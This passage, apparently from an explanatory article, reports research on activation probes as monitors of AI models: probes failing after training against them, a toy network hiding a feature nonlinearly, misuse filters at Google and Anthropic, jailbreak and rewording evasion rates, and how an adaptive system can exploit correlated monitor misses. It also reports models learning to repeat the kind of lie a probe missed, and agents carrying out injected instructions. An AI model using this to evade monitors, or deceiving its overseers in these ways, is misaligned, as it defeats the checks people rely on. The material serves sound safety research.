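Fel and colleagues propose five increasingly flexible tests to distinguish the possible reasons the original probe failed: reusing the old probe, fitting a new linear probe at the same layer, fitting a nonlinear probe there, trying another layer, and having a different model read the text. If a new linear probe works, the concept has only moved. If only a nonlinear probe works, the model now encodes the concept in a more complicated way.

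A probe fitted before training sometimes only needs a new threshold afterwards. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) applied a probe fitted to an original model to later versions trained with reinforcement learning. The probe predicts whether a problem has a derivable answer, and a positive score means yes. In ten runs that the paper describes as collapsed, problems without a derivable answer averaged between +2 and +13, so the old threshold would misclassify a typical one. But problems with a derivable answer averaged between +22 and +27, and the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so a higher threshold would have separated the two groups well.

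The original probe degraded more in the longest harmfulness run with a gradient through the probe. After 400 updates, its AUROC had fallen to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87, and nonlinear ones did only slightly better, so the activations still encoded harmfulness, but in a different way.

Penalizing a model for using a concept, rather than for representing it, might do less damage. Fel and colleagues tried this on sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user wrongly objects to an answer. They penalized OLMo models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters when the models' preference for one reply over another depended on a direction that represented sycophancy. The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all the benefits of its preference training without becoming more sycophantic, and the method also worked on the larger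 two. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe was perfect.

Fel and colleagues' most worrying result comes from a small artificial network. As an extreme version of a detector penalty, they removed the direction that carried an unwanted feature and continued training. When they updated the removed direction every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a new linear probe could read. When they updated it at least every 10 steps, linear probes found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe could still recover the feature almost perfectly, and the network kept using it.

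The network had combined the unwanted feature with a harmless one. In a simplified version, the unwanted feature u and the harmless feature c each equal +1 or −1, and the network stores their product, u·c. If c is +1 half the time for either value of u, so is the product, and a linear probe can't recover u from it. A later layer that also has c can recover u by computing (u·c)·c = u.

This gives some support to Nanda's worry that refitting a probe too often during training could make a model unreadable, but the evidence so far is a single run of a toy network. In the harmfulness experiments, the researchers refitted the probe after every update, and new linear probes still worked well after 50 updates. Larger models and longer training might produce the nonlinear encoding, but nobody has yet shown this for a language model trained against a probe.

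Most of these successful refits also used transcripts or answers that researchers had already labelled. Replaying those examples tests whether a probe can still detect the old kind of misbehaviour in the trained model, but not whether a new probe would recognize a kind of deception that first appeared during training and that nobody has labelled.

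## How monitors perform in use, and how good they need to be

A probe may still be worth running on a model that nobody has trained against it, even if such training could defeat it. Google uses probes this way to stop people from misusing Gemini, and Anthropic has built them into the safeguards for Claude. The users these probes have to stop are the closest match in practice to the image attackers. They can reword a request as often as they like and learn from each refusal that the attempt failed, but they can't follow the probe's gradient.

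### A few bad cases among a million

Suppose 100 out of a million requests are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms and about 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. Refusing every flagged request would turn away far more honest users than attackers. But the monitor has cut a million requests down to about 10,000, which a slower and more expensive monitor can check. If the second monitor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it leaves 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, and misses nine more bad requests.

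False alarms add up when a monitor watches an AI agent that makes many attempts at a task. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, at a false positive rate of 5% per attempt, ten independent harmless attempts set off at least one alarm 40.1% of the time. Gao tested probes on an agent that had read prompt injections, with ten attempts at each task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting which attempts would carry out the injected instruction. But when Gao set the threshold so that at most 5% of tasks should have a false alarm on any harmless attempt, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks that included a bad attempt.

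Gao had planned for at least 40 such tasks and considers the result provisional. Activations did substantially improve detection at low false-alarm rates in two of the four settings tested.

Setting the threshold also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a monitor flags at most 5% of harmless cases, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a limit of 0.05%, the same formula gives about 6,000. The threshold may also stop being right when the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates to the model can change a frozen probe's false positive rate while barely changing its AUROC.

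### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues had to separate requests for help with cyberattacks from ordinary security work, which can look very similar. When setting alarm thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on an unrelated harmless request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and 50 consecutive harmful ones score +10 each while the rest score −1. The average is about −0.999, so the harmful tokens barely affect a probe that averages all the scores. The design Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result, which here is 10. In a more sensitive design, a single token's score can determine the result.

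The table compares these designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the text of the request. To create the reworded attacks, another Gemini model disguised harmful requests as more innocent ones.

| Monitor | Ordinary attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Reworded attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
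| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Probe that uses single tokens | 8.35% | 0.0% | 3.94% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Rewording raised the selected probe's miss rate about fivefold. It roughly doubled the miss rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the problem isn't unique to probes. The single-token probe flags 44% of harmless long prompts, so its seemingly far greater robustness is misleading. On a collection of publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the selected probe missed only 2.41%, a lower rate than on undisguised attacks. A developer who had tested only those jailbreaks would have wrongly concluded that disguising attacks barely affects the probe. The evaluation guidelines for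 image defences warn against this mistake.

The 42.46% comes from one rewording per request. If an attacker could try three rewordings with independent results, at least one would get through about 81% of the time. Most of these attackers would also set off at least one alarm, but an alarm helps only if someone acts on it.

Kramár and colleagues then paired the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the probe's score alone for clear cases at either end of its scale and sent the uncertain ones to Flash. Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model on every request. The pair made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, though the saving is large at either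 figure.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's first experiments with this approach also aimed to cut costs. A separate classifier added about 25% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. Retraining only the main model's last layer did about as well as a classifier a quarter of the model's size. However, the attacks in this test came from people who were trying to get past other classifiers. The researchers warned that results might be worse against someone attacking the probes directly, and cited Carlini and Wagner on why direct attacks need to be tested.

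The production system got a test of that kind. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that reads all of Claude's layers while Claude writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier made from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the whole exchange. The final score is

0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

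In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 sent to the second stage and 500 flagged for refusal. Even if all 500 flags were mistakes, that would be a twentieth of the false alarms in the example above.

Anthropic also paid people to attack this system and three others. The attackers looked for a single strategy that would get Claude to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

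| System | Relative cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

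The last system uses by far the least compute, but there is weaker evidence that it is the most robust. If its true vulnerability rate were the same as that of the system above it, there would be about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. Both figures treat attempts as independent, which is only roughly right. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

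Attackers spent roughly 1,736 hours on the last system, and none found a strategy that got detailed answers to all eight questions. The third system had also held up in the paid programme, where nobody found a strategy that got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme then succeeded against it, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The result for the last system is therefore good evidence that it withstands attackers with a few dozen hours to spend, but much weaker evidence that it withstands a well-resourced team.

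Getting past a filter can also reduce the model's ability. Two evasion techniques that Cunningham and colleagues tried lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The image attackers faced no comparable loss. But the two techniques lowered the score by such different amounts that others probably exist that would lower it less, as the researchers point out.

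Anthropic argues in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. The paper doesn't really test this. It compares the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, and the probe does about as well as the Haiku classifier. Reading the hidden layers gave image detectors no general protection once attackers took it into account.

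### When reading activations adds little

A probe adds little when the output already shows the fault. If a model cheats by copying a wrong answer from its prompt, a program can catch every case by comparing the two answers, so a probe can at best match it. Wong and colleagues found a similar result with invented biographies.

Gao argues that a fixed model computes its activations from the text it processes, so they can't contain information about a case that isn't in that text and the model's weights. A monitor with the full text and unlimited ability to analyse it could therefore do at least as well as any probe. But real monitors have limited ability, and a probe may find in the activations what a text monitor would need far more computation or training data to work out.

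This limit doesn't apply to the two models that gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, because they differed in their weights. Probes are most likely to be worth having in cases like this, but the misuse filters don't test such cases, since a careful reader can usually recognize a harmful request.

### Random noise and scarce examples

Probes make some errors even without an attacker. The same model can produce slightly different activations for the same prompt, because chips round numbers differently depending on the number format and how many requests they process at once. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often this changes a probe's verdict in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Between runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed for probes that read the prompt, compared with 2.8% for probes that read the model's answer.

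Most of that increase came from changes in the text. A tiny rounding difference can make the model choose a different word, which then changes the rest of the answer. Where the generated words differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where they matched. The probes ranked cases almost exactly as well as before, and verdicts changed equally often in both directions. Khatri used film reviews and spam messages, so the percentages may not carry over to a monitor that flags one exchange in 2,000. This kind of noise is fairly harmless because nobody chooses which cases it affects.

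Scarce training data is a more serious problem for monitors of AI misbehaviour, since a developer may have only a few confirmed cases. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on 1 to 10 bad examples, either of spam or of dishonest answers. They added either an equal number of harmless examples or all the harmless examples they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). For their five best probes, using all the harmless examples instead of an equal number raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. The share of bad cases caught at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for honesty.

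Adding bad examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding enough to make the set ten or twenty times as large made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the language model's style. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer examples.

These results suggest that an overseer could build a useful probe soon after the first confirmed incidents. But a probe trained only on incidents that somebody caught may learn to recognise the misbehaviour that was already easiest to notice. The most useful training examples would be the ones nobody has found. Tyagi and Heimersheim also caution that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, so success in detecting it doesn't guarantee success with new and complex forms of misbehaviour.

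### Ten attempts against the same monitor

A monitor that misses half of all bad actions sounds poor, but it can be very effective against a system that acts repeatedly. If the system makes ten attempts and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one catch is

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Now suppose the monitor always catches half of the possible strategies and never catches the other half. A system that picks a new strategy at random each time still has a 99.9% chance of being caught. If it picks one at random and sticks to it, the chance is 50%. If it always uses a strategy that the monitor misses, the chance is zero. The monitor is the same in all three cases and would score 50% on a test set that covers the strategies evenly.

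Adaptation matters because it makes a monitor's misses correlated. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, for example, training led the model to repeat the kind of lie that the probe missed. An average catch rate is informative only for a system whose actions don't depend on what the monitor misses.

A monitor can be useful even if the strongest attacks defeat it. Many users who misuse a model have little skill or patience, and a filter that stops most of them prevents harm even if an expert can get past it. A monitor that catches an AI agent's misbehaviour only half the time can also reveal a persistent problem early, provided the agent hasn't adapted to it and someone investigates the alarms. An overseer needs much stronger evidence that a monitor works when a single undetected action could be catastrophic, or when the AI can search for a weakness without setting off an alarm that anyone acts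 on. In those cases, the overseer needs to know how often the monitor catches the strategy the AI would actually use.

### Combining monitors

If one monitor has blind spots, an obvious remedy is to add another that has different ones. How much this helps depends on how often the two miss the same cases. For two monitors that each miss 10% of bad cases, the share that both miss is

0.01 + 0.09 · ρ

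Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of cases, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share of cases that both miss is 1% if the misses are independent, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same cases, which means the second monitor adds nothing.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores also stopped more of the recorded attacks than pairing two classifiers did. These results are a good reason to combine a monitor that reads activations with one that reads text. But the researchers measured the correlation on attacks that people had already made, and an attacker trying to get past both monitors will concentrate on the cases they both miss.

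Image detectors have a discouraging record on this point. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. One was feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's outputs for the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. Its inventors had reported 99.74% accuracy on a mix of natural images and attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

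Colour reduction made attacks on CIFAR-10 harder, raising the average distortion an attacker needed from 0.214 to 0.945, but that was still too small to see. Smoothing gave no protection, with an average of 0.205. Using both was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. Warren He and colleagues also combined three detectors that weren't designed to work together. An attacker who knew all three needed barely more distortion than to get past the strongest one alone. Adversarial examples made for one defence often got past others too, which may explain why combining them helped so little.

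Those attackers had full knowledge of every part and could search for an image that evaded all the detectors at once. The people who attacked Anthropic's system had neither advantage, which may be why its combination of monitors held up better. Adding monitors makes a successful attack harder to find by trial and error, but it doesn't ensure that none exists.

How the monitors are combined also matters. Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad cases, a second monitor catches 90%, and their misses are independent. If either can raise the alarm alone, they catch 99.5%, but their false alarms add up. If the second monitor checks only what the probe flags, they catch 85.5%, with far fewer false alarms. This second arrangement takes much less computation, but anyone who can reliably evade the probe also avoids the second monitor, a weakness Cunningham and colleagues pointed out in their earlier study.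 An overseer could reduce this weakness by also sending a random sample of unflagged cases to the second monitor. At a sampling rate of 1%, the second monitor would still check about one in every hundred actions by a system that always evades the probe. That would probably expose repeated bad behaviour that the second monitor can recognise, but it would do little to stop a single catastrophic action.
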